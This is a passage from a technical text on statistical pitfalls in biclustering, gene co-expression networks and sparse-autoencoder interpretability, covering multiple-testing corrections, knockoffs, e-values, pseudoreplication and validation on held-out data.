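The rows (1, 3, 6) and (4, 6, 9) have $H = 0$, because the second is the first plus 3. Changing the 9 to a 12 raises $H$ to 0.5.

A low score is weak evidence of a shared process, because a block in which no gene changes also scores zero. *A systematic comparison and evaluation of biclustering methods for gene expression data* (Prelić, Bleuler and colleagues, 2006) ran the algorithm on artificial tables, and the largest blocks it found consisted mainly of unchanged entries. Small blocks also score well by chance. In pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a block of $n$ rows and $m$ columns has an expected score of $\sigma^2(1-\frac1n)(1-\frac1m)$,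 which is only a quarter of $\sigma^2$ for a 2 by 2 block. But genes that respond in proportion to one another can score badly. If $a_{ij} = \alpha_i\beta_j$, then $H$ is the variance of the $\alpha$s times the variance of the $\beta$s, which can be large even though the genes are exactly proportional.

The user sets a maximum score $\delta$, and the algorithm looks for a large block below it. It starts from the whole table, calculates the average squared residue of each row and column, deletes the row or column with the highest average, and recalculates until $H$ falls to $\delta$. On large tables it first deletes many rows or columns at a time. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate step without looking ahead, and it can destroy the block it should find.

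For example, in *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, Padilha and Campello (2017) planted blocks of 50 genes by 50 samples in tables of 500 by 200. Every entry in a block was 5, and the other entries in the table were random with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a block has a perfect score. But at the start of the search, its rows contain both fives and ordinary values, so their average squared residue is about 4.5, compared with about 1 for the other rows. The algorithm therefore deletes the rows it should keep.

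After the deletions, the algorithm adds back columns and rows whose average squared residue, measured against the block, is no higher than $H$. These additions can't raise the score, but the added genes may not belong there. An inactive gene fits any block with little variation, and if the block has only a few columns, many unrelated genes fit by chance. Prelić and colleagues found that in one of their artificial scenarios, the algorithm tended to return large groups of genes over just a few columns.

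A second run on the same table would return the same block. To find another, Cheng and Church replaced the entries of the first block with random numbers and searched again. Padilha and Campello note that the random numbers rarely form a pattern of their own but can severely damage other blocks that overlap with the first. If two 50 by 50 blocks share 30 rows and 30 columns, replacing the first block's entries also replaces 900 of the second's 2,500. The blocks the algorithm finds later therefore depend on which block it finds first.

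### Weighted co-expression networks

The module eigengenes of the previous section usually come from weighted gene co-expression network analysis, or WGCNA, which clusters genes over all samples. Langfelder and Horvath (2008), in *WGCNA*, presented the standard software for it. The method first turns the correlation between each pair of genes into a link strength by raising it to a power $\beta$:

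$$a_{ij} = |\mathrm{cor}(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)|^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 9$, a correlation of 0.9 becomes a link of 0.39, while a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.002. This weakens low correlations without a hard cutoff. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) says cutoffs are probably the most widespread way to build such networks but have several problems.

The next step replaces each link with the topological overlap, which is high when two genes have strong links to the same other genes:

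$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + \sum_{u\neq i,j} a_{iu}\,a_{uj}}{\min(k_i,k_j) + 1 - a_{ij}}, \qquad k_i = \sum_{u\neq i} a_{iu}$$

The software then builds a tree by starting with each gene on its own and repeatedly joining the two groups with the highest average overlap. To obtain modules, it cuts the tree into branches at heights that depend on each branch's shape, drops branches below a minimum size and merges modules whose eigengenes are similar.

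All of these settings affect the result. Users normally choose the power at which the network comes closest to being "scale-free", with a few highly connected genes and many poorly connected ones. This criterion doesn't measure whether the modules are real. *Structural variations in papaya genomes* used a power of 16 and a minimum module size of 30 genes, while *Establishing Molecular Subgroups of CD8+ T Cell-Associated Genes in the Ovarian Cancer* used a power of 8 and a minimum of 200. A tight group of 100 genes could be a module under the first settings, but under the second it would have to join a larger module or be left out.

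Small samples are a more serious problem. *Identification of crucial genes involved in pathogenesis of regional weakening* applied WGCNA with a power of 18 to six samples of diseased aorta and four controls, and reported nine modules. With ten samples, two unrelated genes have a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about 0.5% of the time. Five thousand genes form 12.5 million pairs, so nearly 70,000 pairs would have correlations this strong by chance. A high power doesn't remove these pairs, because it preserves the strongest correlations, including those that arise by chance.

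Mixing patients and controls also creates correlations between genes. If two genes each differ between the groups by two standard deviations and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation across all ten samples is about 0.5. A module of such genes will correlate with the disease, but that correlation adds little to the fact that the individual genes differ.

Russell, Aqil and colleagues (2023), in *Gene communities in co-expression networks across different tissues*, took more precautions. They warn that correlation matrices are unreliable when there are at least as many genes as samples, so they limited their analysis to 203 highly variable genes, with 162 to 604 samples per tissue. They also calculated each module's significance against a null model designed for correlation matrices. They found seven modules, five of them shared by several tissues.

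### Tests of the methods

Prelić and colleagues compared five biclustering algorithms with hierarchical clustering and with Bimax, a simple algorithm of their own. Bimax turns every entry into "on" or "off" and lists every block of "on" entries that isn't part of a larger one. In artificial tables with ten separate groups and no noise, Bimax and two of the other algorithms, ISA and Samba, recovered more than 90% of the planted groups. Hierarchical clustering did too when given the right number of groups, but its performance dropped sharply once the groups overlapped even slightly.

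The researchers then analysed 2,993 yeast genes under 173 stress conditions and counted the blocks that were enriched for a known function, meaning they contained more genes with that function than expected by chance. More than 90% of the blocks from Bimax and ISA were enriched, compared with about 30% of those from the Cheng–Church algorithm. However, this test concerns only the genes in a block. It provides no evidence that the algorithm chose the right samples, and the purpose of biclustering is to select samples as well as genes.

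Padilha and Campello objected that the artificial tables in this comparison suited only a few of the algorithms. They tested 17 algorithms on 4,080 artificial tables, using the kinds of pattern that each algorithm could find. They varied the noise, the number and size of the blocks, and two forms of overlap. No algorithm did well in all five scenarios. Bimax did well in four, but it had an advantage because its minimum block size was set to the true size.

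On 27 real expression datasets, 532 of the 2,700 blocks (20%) from the Cheng–Church algorithm were enriched, compared with 38 of 40 for ISA and 146 of 146 for Plaid, which models a table as a sum of overlapping layers. Such percentages favour algorithms that return few blocks, and Plaid returned no blocks in two of the datasets. Padilha and Campello also ran randomized algorithms 30 times on each dataset and kept the run with the highest share of enriched blocks, which inflates their percentages.

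In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018) compared 42 methods on nine datasets from bacteria, yeast, humans and simulations. For all but the human data, they derived the correct modules from known regulatory networks, for example by grouping genes under the same regulator. They divided each score by the score for randomly permuted modules, and tuned each method on one dataset before testing it on another.

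The best methods were versions of independent component analysis. Like SVD, it writes the table as a sum of components, but it makes them as statistically independent as possible instead of placing them at right angles. It lost its lead over clustering when there were fewer samples. Biclustering did no better than ordinary clustering overall, and most of the biclustering methods designed for complex patterns scored little better than the random permutations, or worse. WGCNA needed little tuning but was more sensitive to noise than most methods.

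This doesn't refute the case for biclustering. Each dataset contained hundreds of samples from very different conditions, and Saelens and colleagues accept that biclustering might do better where the differences are subtle. The human results are also hard to interpret. On human data, the methods generally did no better than random on the original measure. The researchers attributed this to errors in the reference network and switched to another measure. But the benchmark does show that a method that can represent local patterns isn't necessarily good at finding them.

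### Blocks that arise by chance

One reason is that large tables contain many local patterns by chance. Consider a table of 1,000 genes by 1,000 samples in which each entry is on with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. This is a realistic share, since on entries never exceeded about 6% in the data of Prelić and colleagues. The probability that a particular 3 by 3 block is entirely on is $0.05^9$, or about two in a trillion. But there are 166 million ways to choose three rows and as many ways to choose three columns. The expected number of all-on blocks of size $k$ by $k$ is

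$$E_k = \binom{1000}{k}^{2}\times 0.05^{\,k^2}$$

| Block size | Expected number in the random table |
| --- | --- |
| 2 by 2 | 1.6 million |
| 3 by 3 | 54,000 |
| 4 by 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.0000002 |

Finding three genes all on in the same three samples would be remarkable if a researcher had named those genes and samples in advance, but finding such a block by searching the table is not evidence of any structure. Even a 4 by 4 block found this way is unremarkable, while a 5 by 5 block would be strong evidence that the entries are not independent.

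The dividing line moves if some genes are on more often than others. If half the genes are on 9% of the time and the other half 1%, the table still has 5% of its entries on, but the expected number of 4 by 4 blocks rises from 2.6 to about 2,000. A random table should therefore have the same number of on entries in each row and column as the real one. One way to make such a table is to start with the real one and repeatedly find two rows and two columns whose four shared entries are on at two opposite corners and off at the other two, then swap on and off. The researcher then runs the same biclustering algorithm, with the same settings, on many such tables and compares the sizes of the blocks with those in the real table.

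The 2024 survey *Biclustering data analysis* describes biclusters as blocks that meet criteria for both homogeneity and statistical significance, but the mean squared residue measures only homogeneity.

### Testing groups on the data that defined them

After dividing samples or cells into groups, researchers usually ask which genes differ between the groups. Using the same data for both steps is called double dipping. The clustering algorithm chose the groups because they differ, so an ordinary test will find a difference even if there are no real groups.

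The problem arises even with a single gene. Suppose its expression in 100 samples follows one normal distribution, and a researcher splits the samples at the median. The mean of the upper half will be about 1.6 standard deviations above that of the lower half, and the standard deviation within each half will be only about 0.6 of the original. A t-test comparing the halves gives a statistic of about 13 and a p-value below $10^{-20}$, although all the samples come from one population.

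Splitting the samples into a training set and a test set doesn't solve this. The researcher can find the groups in the training set, but assigning the test samples to those groups still uses the test samples' own expression values. In the example, the test samples above the training set's median would again average about 1.6 standard deviations more than those below it.

Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten developed a solution for hierarchical clustering that uses selective inference, which means calculating the p-value in a way that allows for how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. Let $d$ be the distance between the averages of two clusters, taken over all genes together. Their p-value is

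$$p = P(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S)$$

Here $\phi$ is a random distance, distributed as it would be if the two clusters had the same true average and the researcher had fixed them in advance. $S$ is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still have produced these two clusters. To find $S$, the method moves the clusters closer together or further apart and computes when the clustering would change. Clustering separates even pure noise into distant groups, so $S$ leaves out small distances and a large $d$ is no longer surprising. The method assumes normally distributed noise, and the user must know or estimate its variance.

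Count splitting, which Anna Neufeld, Witten and colleagues proposed for single-cell RNA-seq, divides each measurement rather than the set of cells. Each of a gene's $X$ reads in a cell is independently assigned to a training table with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise to a test table. The researcher clusters the cells using the training table and looks for differences between the clusters in the test table. Every cell is in both tables, so the researcher doesn't have to assign held-out cells to clusters found in the others.

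The two parts of a count have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_{\text{train}}, X_{\text{test}}) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(\mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{E}(X))$$

If $X$ has a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean, so the covariance is zero, and the two parts are in fact independent. Gene counts often have a variance larger than their mean. The two parts then remain correlated, and chance variation in the training table partly carries over to the test table.

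### Groups of neurons, SAE latents and inputs

Count splitting doesn't work for activations, which are not counts and have almost no measurement noise to divide. But interpretability researchers can run new text or images through the network instead. If they find a group of SAE latents that tend to be active together, they can check whether the same latents also tend to be active together in new documents. The documents need to be new because more tokens from the old ones would add little.

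Groups of inputs are harder to test. New inputs have to be assigned to the groups by their activations, so the groups are bound to differ in those activations. The test has to use something else, such as labels that weren't used to form the groups or the effects of an ablation.

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) cluster images by the activations they produce in a layer of an image network. They rescale each unit's activations by their largest absolute value and use HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave isolated points out. They interpret the images in each group as examples of a concept that the layer has learned. Their procedure doesn't compare these groups with groups found in randomized data. This comparison would be easy to add by shuffling each unit's values among the images and clustering again. Shuffling keeps each unit's distribution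 but breaks its link with the other units.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, group neurons instead. For a given neuron, they look for the most influential neurons in the previous layer. They collect the image patches that most strongly activate each of these neurons, cluster each neuron's patches, and group neurons whose patch clusters are similar. They choose the number of patch clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score requires at least two clusters, so it can't be used to conclude that a neuron's patches form just one.

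Cao and colleagues also intervene on the network, for instance by masking neurons associated with suspected biases. These interventions are good evidence that those neurons matter. To test whether the grouping matters too, one could compare the effect of removing a group with the effect of removing equally influential neurons from different groups.

The closest counterpart to biclustering is the method of Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, which groups neurons, images and pixels at once. With $A_j$ for the activations of layer $j$ and $D_i$ for the pixel values in colour channel $i$, both with one column per image, it looks for non-negative matrices such that

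$$A_j \approx O_j F, \qquad D_i \approx P_i F$$

The shared matrix $F$ gives the strength of each component in each image, while $O_j$ and $P_i$ give each component's weights on neurons and pixels. The method returns as many components as the user requests, even if the table has fewer real groups.

Saini and Papalexakis applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They compared the components with broader image categories that were not used in training, which is a fairer check than looking at activations again. But the components depended partly on the pixels, so images of the sea might be grouped together because they are blue, even if the network does nothing to group them. Repeating the analysis with a randomised network would show how much of the grouping comes from the images.

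The chance-block calculation gives a rough baseline for SAE latents. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier has 64 of its 16,384 latents active on each token, so the average latent is active on 0.4% of tokens. If latents were active independently and equally often, a million tokens would contain about 26 million blocks of three latents all active on the same three tokens, but only about 0.4 blocks of four latents all active on the same four tokens. Latents differ in how often they are active, which would make larger chance blocks more common.

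Li, Michaud and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), compared groups of latents with a random baseline. They grouped latents that were active in the same stretches of text and found that the members of a group tended to have much more similar directions than when the labels were shuffled. Chance can't explain this, but the way the SAE is built might explain part of it. A latent's activation depends on the product $\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so two latents with similar encoder directions will tend to be active on the same tokens in any network. An SAE trained on a randomised network would be a better baseline than shuffled labels, because it would have the same built-in link between direction and activation.

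## Testing thousands of features at once

Researchers with a table of genes or SAE latents often test every row against a label, such as whether tissue is tumour or healthy, or whether a review is favourable or unfavourable. If an SAE has 32,768 latents and none is related to the label, each still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so about 1,638 will pass. Some will look very convincing, since the smallest p-value will typically be around 0.00002. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the best-known case of this problem, a 2009 study in which uncorrected tests found brain activity in a dead salmon.

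### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so with $m$ tests and a threshold of $\alpha/m$, the chance of at least one false positive is at most $\alpha$, however the tests are correlated. For 32,768 latents, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0000015, and a latent passes only if its difference is at least 4.8 standard errors instead of 2.

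Small samples often can't reach such thresholds. In the earlier example with four tumours and four healthy samples, the smallest possible p-value was 2/70, or 0.029, so no gene could have passed a Bonferroni correction for even two tests.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which accepts some false findings as long as they make up a small share of the list. Their procedure sorts the p-values and compares the $k$th smallest with $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target FDR. It finds the largest $k$ that passes and reports the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten tests and a target of 0.05:

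| Rank | p-value | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects five features. They include the third, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its limit. Bonferroni correction would select only the first, and uncorrected testing would select six.

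If all ten null hypotheses were true, we would expect $10 \times 0.024 = 0.24$ features to have a p-value of 0.024 or less. Five features do, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them is $0.24 / 5 = 4.8\%$. The procedure picks the longest list whose estimate stays within the target.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Carlson (2025) points out in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* that SAE latents probably depend on one another in more complicated ways. A stricter version of the procedure allows any dependence, but for 32,768 tests it makes every p-value limit about 11 times smaller. Carlson's method limits the probability of $k$ or more false findings, where the researcher chooses $k$. It also allows any dependence, but it loses less power because it resamples the data instead of assuming the worst case.

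### The q-value and the empirical null

The Benjamini–Hochberg estimate is cautious because it assumes that every null hypothesis could be true. John Storey's q-value tries to estimate the true share. If a latent has no relation to the label, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while latents with a real relation mostly have small p-values. The large p-values therefore come mainly from true null hypotheses, and their number gives an estimate of the share $\pi_0$ of such hypotheses:

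$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{p_j > \lambda\}}{(1-\lambda)\,m}, \qquad q_i = \min_{t \ge p_i} \frac{\hat\pi_0\, m\, t}{\#\{p_j \le t\}}$$

Suppose we set $\lambda = 0.5$ and 13,000 of 32,768 latents have p-values above 0.5. If all the null hypotheses were true, we would expect 16,384, so $\hat\pi_0$ is about 0.79. If 500 latents have p-values of 0.001 or less, about 26 of them, or 5%, should be false. A latent's q-value describes the whole list down to that latent. The last latent's probability of being false is higher than its q-value, because the stronger latents above it lower the average.

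These methods all need correct p-values. Bradley Efron showed that correlations between genes can make standard p-values misleading across a whole experiment. Under the null hypothesis, each gene's test result, converted to a z-value, should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With thousands of independent genes for which the null hypothesis holds, the histogram of z-values would closely match that distribution. Correlated genes deviate together by chance, so the histogram from any one experiment can be much wider or narrower.

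Efron fits a normal curve to the centre of the histogram, where most genes are presumably unrelated to the label, and uses this "empirical null" in place of the theoretical one. Among 5,000 unrelated genes, the theoretical null predicts about 14 z-values beyond 3 in either direction. If the centre of the histogram has a standard deviation of 1.5, the empirical null predicts about 230.

The method assumes that most genes are unrelated to the label. If a disease slightly changes thousands of genes, their real effects will widen the centre of the distribution and the method will treat them as noise. A normal curve may also fit SAE latents badly, because many are active in only a few texts.

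### Knockoffs for SAE latents

The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the tasks statisticians could take up. Enkhbayar (2025) made an early attempt for SAEs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using a method called Model-X knockoffs. Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and ran them through a small open language model, Pythia-70M, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The analysis kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

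A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but the computer generates it without using the labels. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression to all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and compared the weights of each pair:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many of those with $W_j \ge t$ are there by chance. The method selects latents above the smallest $t$ for which

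$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 latents. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the threshold when the test is too weak to detect it. The null hypothesis is also that the latent adds nothing once the other 511 are known, which is narrower than "this latent has nothing to do with sentiment". If two latents both respond to praise, either may add little to the other, and the penalty may keep only one. A single number sets how far every knockoff may differ from its original, and the least variable of the 512 latents limits that number. If an informative latent's knockoff is nearly a copy of it, the latent will have difficulty outperforming the knockoff.

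The FDR is an average over many repetitions of a study, so any particular list can be worse. For example, a procedure that reports nothing nine times out of ten and an entirely false list the tenth time has an FDR of 10%. Controlling the FDR at 10% therefore doesn't justify reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which Enkhbayar also suggests researchers can do. The knockoffs are random too, so another draw would probably give a somewhat different list, and the paper reports results from only one random seed.

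The filter that kept 512 latents didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the tests. But the 25% applies only to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important latents.

Even the 10% average is uncertain, because the guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE latents poorly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the three highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of inputs.

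Two further results in the paper are weaker than they seem. The average $W$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average magnitude of $W$ among the rest, but selecting latents by $W$ makes a large gap inevitable. Enkhbayar interprets strongly negative values as a sign of misleading latents. But under the method's assumptions, irrelevant latents have negative values half the time, and the method uses those values to estimate the number of false findings.

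### Sequential tests with e-values

Knockoffs test whether a latent is associated with a label. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) instead ablates the latent on one input after another to test whether the model needs it. It measures the evidence with an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the e-value reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

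An e-value can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. Each new ablation is another bet that multiplies the gambler's money, and the 1 in 20 limit applies to the whole sequence of bets. The researcher can therefore look at the results after every input and stop at any time. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who checks after each addition of data will eventually see a p-value below 0.05 even if there is no effect.

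The e-BH procedure, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, works under any dependence between latents. To report $k$ of $m$ latents at level $\alpha$, each of the $k$ must have an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$. Khera tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". At $\alpha = 0.05$, reporting one latent would have required an e-value of 1,780, while reporting six required about 297 for each. The procedure reported six, and five of them have published interpretations that fit the task.

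Knockoffs with a normal distribution selected no latents in the same data, but this is not strong evidence against them. Under the rule that Enkhbayar used, the fraction above is at least $1/k$ for a list of $k$ latents. At a target of 0.05, the rule therefore selects either no latents or at least 20, so it could not have selected only six.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, developed similar intervals for claims about circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. These intervals remain valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. Using them, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

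### Cells, tokens and independent samples

Correcting for the number of tests does not help if each p-value is far too small to begin with. This happened on a large scale in single-cell RNA-seq, where a few animals can provide thousands of cells. Cells from the same animal resemble one another, so treating them as independent, an error called pseudoreplication, makes the p-values too small.

*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier et al., 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets that also had bulk measurements of the same cell types. The six best methods all began by adding up the gene counts across all the cells from each animal or person to make one "pseudobulk" sample. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers added up cells grouped at random instead, so it had come from keeping track of which animal or person each cell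 belonged to.

They then took untreated samples and split them at random into two groups, so there was no real difference to find. Methods that treated cells as independent still reported hundreds of genes as different. In simulations, adding more cells made the problem worse, while adding more animals reduced it.

Squair and colleagues also checked some results in the laboratory. They compared mice with and without a spinal cord injury, using a pseudobulk method and the most popular cell-level test, and selected 19 genes that only one of the two methods had identified. A separate imaging technique confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk method but only three of the 13 from the cell-level test. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the rest of the evidence. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, which compared 18 methods,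 also favoured pseudobulk. It found that mixed models, which estimate the variation between subjects, reduced false discoveries too.

Tokens pose the same problem. By the formula given earlier, 300 documents of 500 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.1 within documents, provide about as much information as 2,950 independent tokens, rather than 150,000. Standard errors calculated as if the tokens were independent are too small by a factor of about 7.

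Suppose that each document has one label, such as favourable or unfavourable, and that no latent is related to it. If every latent has this correlation and the researcher treats tokens as independent, about 78% of the latents will have p-values below 0.05. About half, or some 16,000 latents, will pass even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000015.

As with cells, the solution is to calculate one value per document and compare the 300 values. Carlson does something like this by recording only whether a latent is active anywhere in a text. A latent is more likely to be active somewhere in a longer text, so the researcher should check that the groups have texts of similar length.

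Researchers who sample many responses from a language model face the same issue. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set held about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough to remain after correction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which one set of 5,200 responses came from only eight prompts, treated the prompt as the unit of analysis throughout.

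Standard corrections for grouped data also need enough groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, the usual minimum is around 50. With 11 to 20 models as the groups, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time.

The independent unit isn't always obvious. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 John-and-Mary sentences and looked for latents that were more active when it failed. Of 24,576 latents, 146 passed the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. The strongest one had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. It was active almost exclusively on the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93% of those and 7.5% of the others.

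The correction had worked, because this latent was associated with failure in these sentences. But the sentences used only eight different objects. For a claim about what makes GPT-2 fail in general, the 45 sentences containing "the keys" are closer to one observation out of eight than to 45 out of 300. Removing the latent did not improve accuracy on those 45 sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

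### Very large samples

Biologists often have too few samples to detect real effects, but interpretability researchers can have so many inputs that almost every latent shows a statistically significant difference between two groups. This happens because few differences in a network are exactly zero.

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) proved a version of this for experiments in which a treatment changes some property of the data. SAE latents rarely represent a single thing, so many that mainly represent something else will still respond slightly to that property. As the sample grows, the probability that all of these latents pass the test approaches 1, even with a Bonferroni correction. This happens because the test statistic for a fixed effect grows with the square root of the sample size $n$, while the Bonferroni cutoff depends only on the number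 of latents $m$ and grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

For example, suppose a latent's mean activation differs by one hundredth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups of inputs. With $n$ independent inputs in total, the expected z-value is $0.01\sqrt{n}/2$. It reaches the cutoff of 4.8 for 32,768 latents at around 920,000 inputs, which is feasible for a language model. Yet group membership would explain only 0.0025% of the latent's variance.

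*From Tokens to Policy* (2026) gives an example of this. Before an SAE sets most of its activations to zero, nearly every latent contains a trace of every property of the input. A test on these dense values with a strict correction selected about 600 latents on average, few of which were the right ones.

With large samples, a researcher should ask how big a difference is rather than whether it exists. They can choose the smallest difference that would matter, say a fifth of a standard deviation, and test whether the true difference is larger. Mencattini and colleagues instead keep the latent with the strongest effect and retest the others, comparing only inputs on which that latent has the same value. Latents that only weakly reflect the same property should then no longer show a significant effect.

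The size of a latent's association can still be a poor guide to the effect of changing that latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then ablated them. In an example they chose afterwards as an illustration, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability that Google's Gemma 2 answered "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

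### Uncounted choices

The number of tests is often larger than the number of latents. A researcher may choose among 12 layers, four token positions, five wordings of the prompt and two activation thresholds, giving 480 possible analyses of each latent. Twenty independent analyses of pure noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A researcher's possible analyses overlap, which lowers the chance, but it can still be well above 5%.

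This can happen without a deliberate search. A researcher who looks at the data and then picks the layer where the pattern seems clearest runs only one formal test, but different data would have led them to another layer. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to running many versions of an analysis, describes such choices as implicit tests that researchers never run and rarely correct for.

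Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured the effect of one such choice, the token at which a latent is ablated. Researchers usually pick the token where the latent is most active. Noël trained six SAEs from the same random start with small differences in training, so that their latents corresponded. In Gemma 2 2B, any two of these SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents. Differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance, and this fell to about zero when Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens.

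Whether ablation effects are scaled can also reverse a result. Noël compared an SAE's rarest latents with similar latents from a partly random SAE. The first group's ablation effects were 0.68 times as large as the second's, but 1.69 times as large after dividing by the size of the change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant. An audit of five well-known papers found that they generally didn't state how they had handled position or scaling, although Noël notes that the researchers may have addressed these issues without reporting it.

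Fixing the choices in advance removes much of this freedom. Carlson suggests that researchers publicly register which SAE they will use before they look at the data. If several choices are equally reasonable, researchers can instead run the analysis with each one and report the full range of results.

### Exploration and confirmation

Many researchers would argue that a first search needs no correction for multiple testing, because its purpose is to suggest ideas and a strict threshold would discard good ones. This is reasonable if they then test the ideas on new data and don't present the first list as a finding.

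The second test still needs a correction, but a much milder one. If a researcher retests all 1,638 false latents from the opening example at a threshold of 0.05, about 82 will pass again. If the researcher retests only the ten most promising latents, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 is enough, however many latents the first search covered. New data also give a fairer estimate of each effect, because chance tends to inflate the effects that look strongest in a large search.

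*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows this pattern for a network trained on particle physics data. It selects candidate latents using one part of the data, tests them on held-out events, and runs interventions on those that pass. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its data to train SAEs on Pythia models, 20% to match latents with concepts, and the last 20% to test the matches by ablation. The ablations supported 45% of the matches, compared with 0.5% for other latents that were about equally active. Some of the remaining 55% may still be correct, because removing one latent can have too small an effect to detect.

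Checking findings in new data can also show how well a statistical correction worked. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) searched 152 conversations with language models for patterns, then checked them in 50 others. Of the 44 patterns that remained significant after correcting for dependence within conversations, 25 replicated (57%), compared with nine of the 30 (30%) that were significant only when each turn of a conversation counted as independent. Some real patterns probably failed to replicate too, because the second set had only 50 conversations.

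A result has to be confirmed on data that weren't used to find it. Noël found several significant results in 96 text sequences, and they also held up in subsets of those sequences, but none of the proposed mechanisms held up when the sample grew to 384. A small labelled set such as TruthfulQA leaves little data to set aside for this check.

New data from the same source will have the same flaws. The latent for "the keys" would probably pass a confirmation test on thousands of new sentences about John and Mary if those sentences mentioned the same eight objects.

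## Comparing a finding with random gene sets and random networks

An association can be real even though almost any other choice of genes or latents would show it too. Correcting for multiple tests and checking results in new data don't detect this problem, because they protect against associations that arise by chance. In breast cancer, most random sets of genes predict how long patients survive. In interpretability, some methods give similar results on a trained network and on one with random weights. Researchers in both fields can check for this by running the same analysis on random alternatives.

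### Signatures of laughter and social defeat

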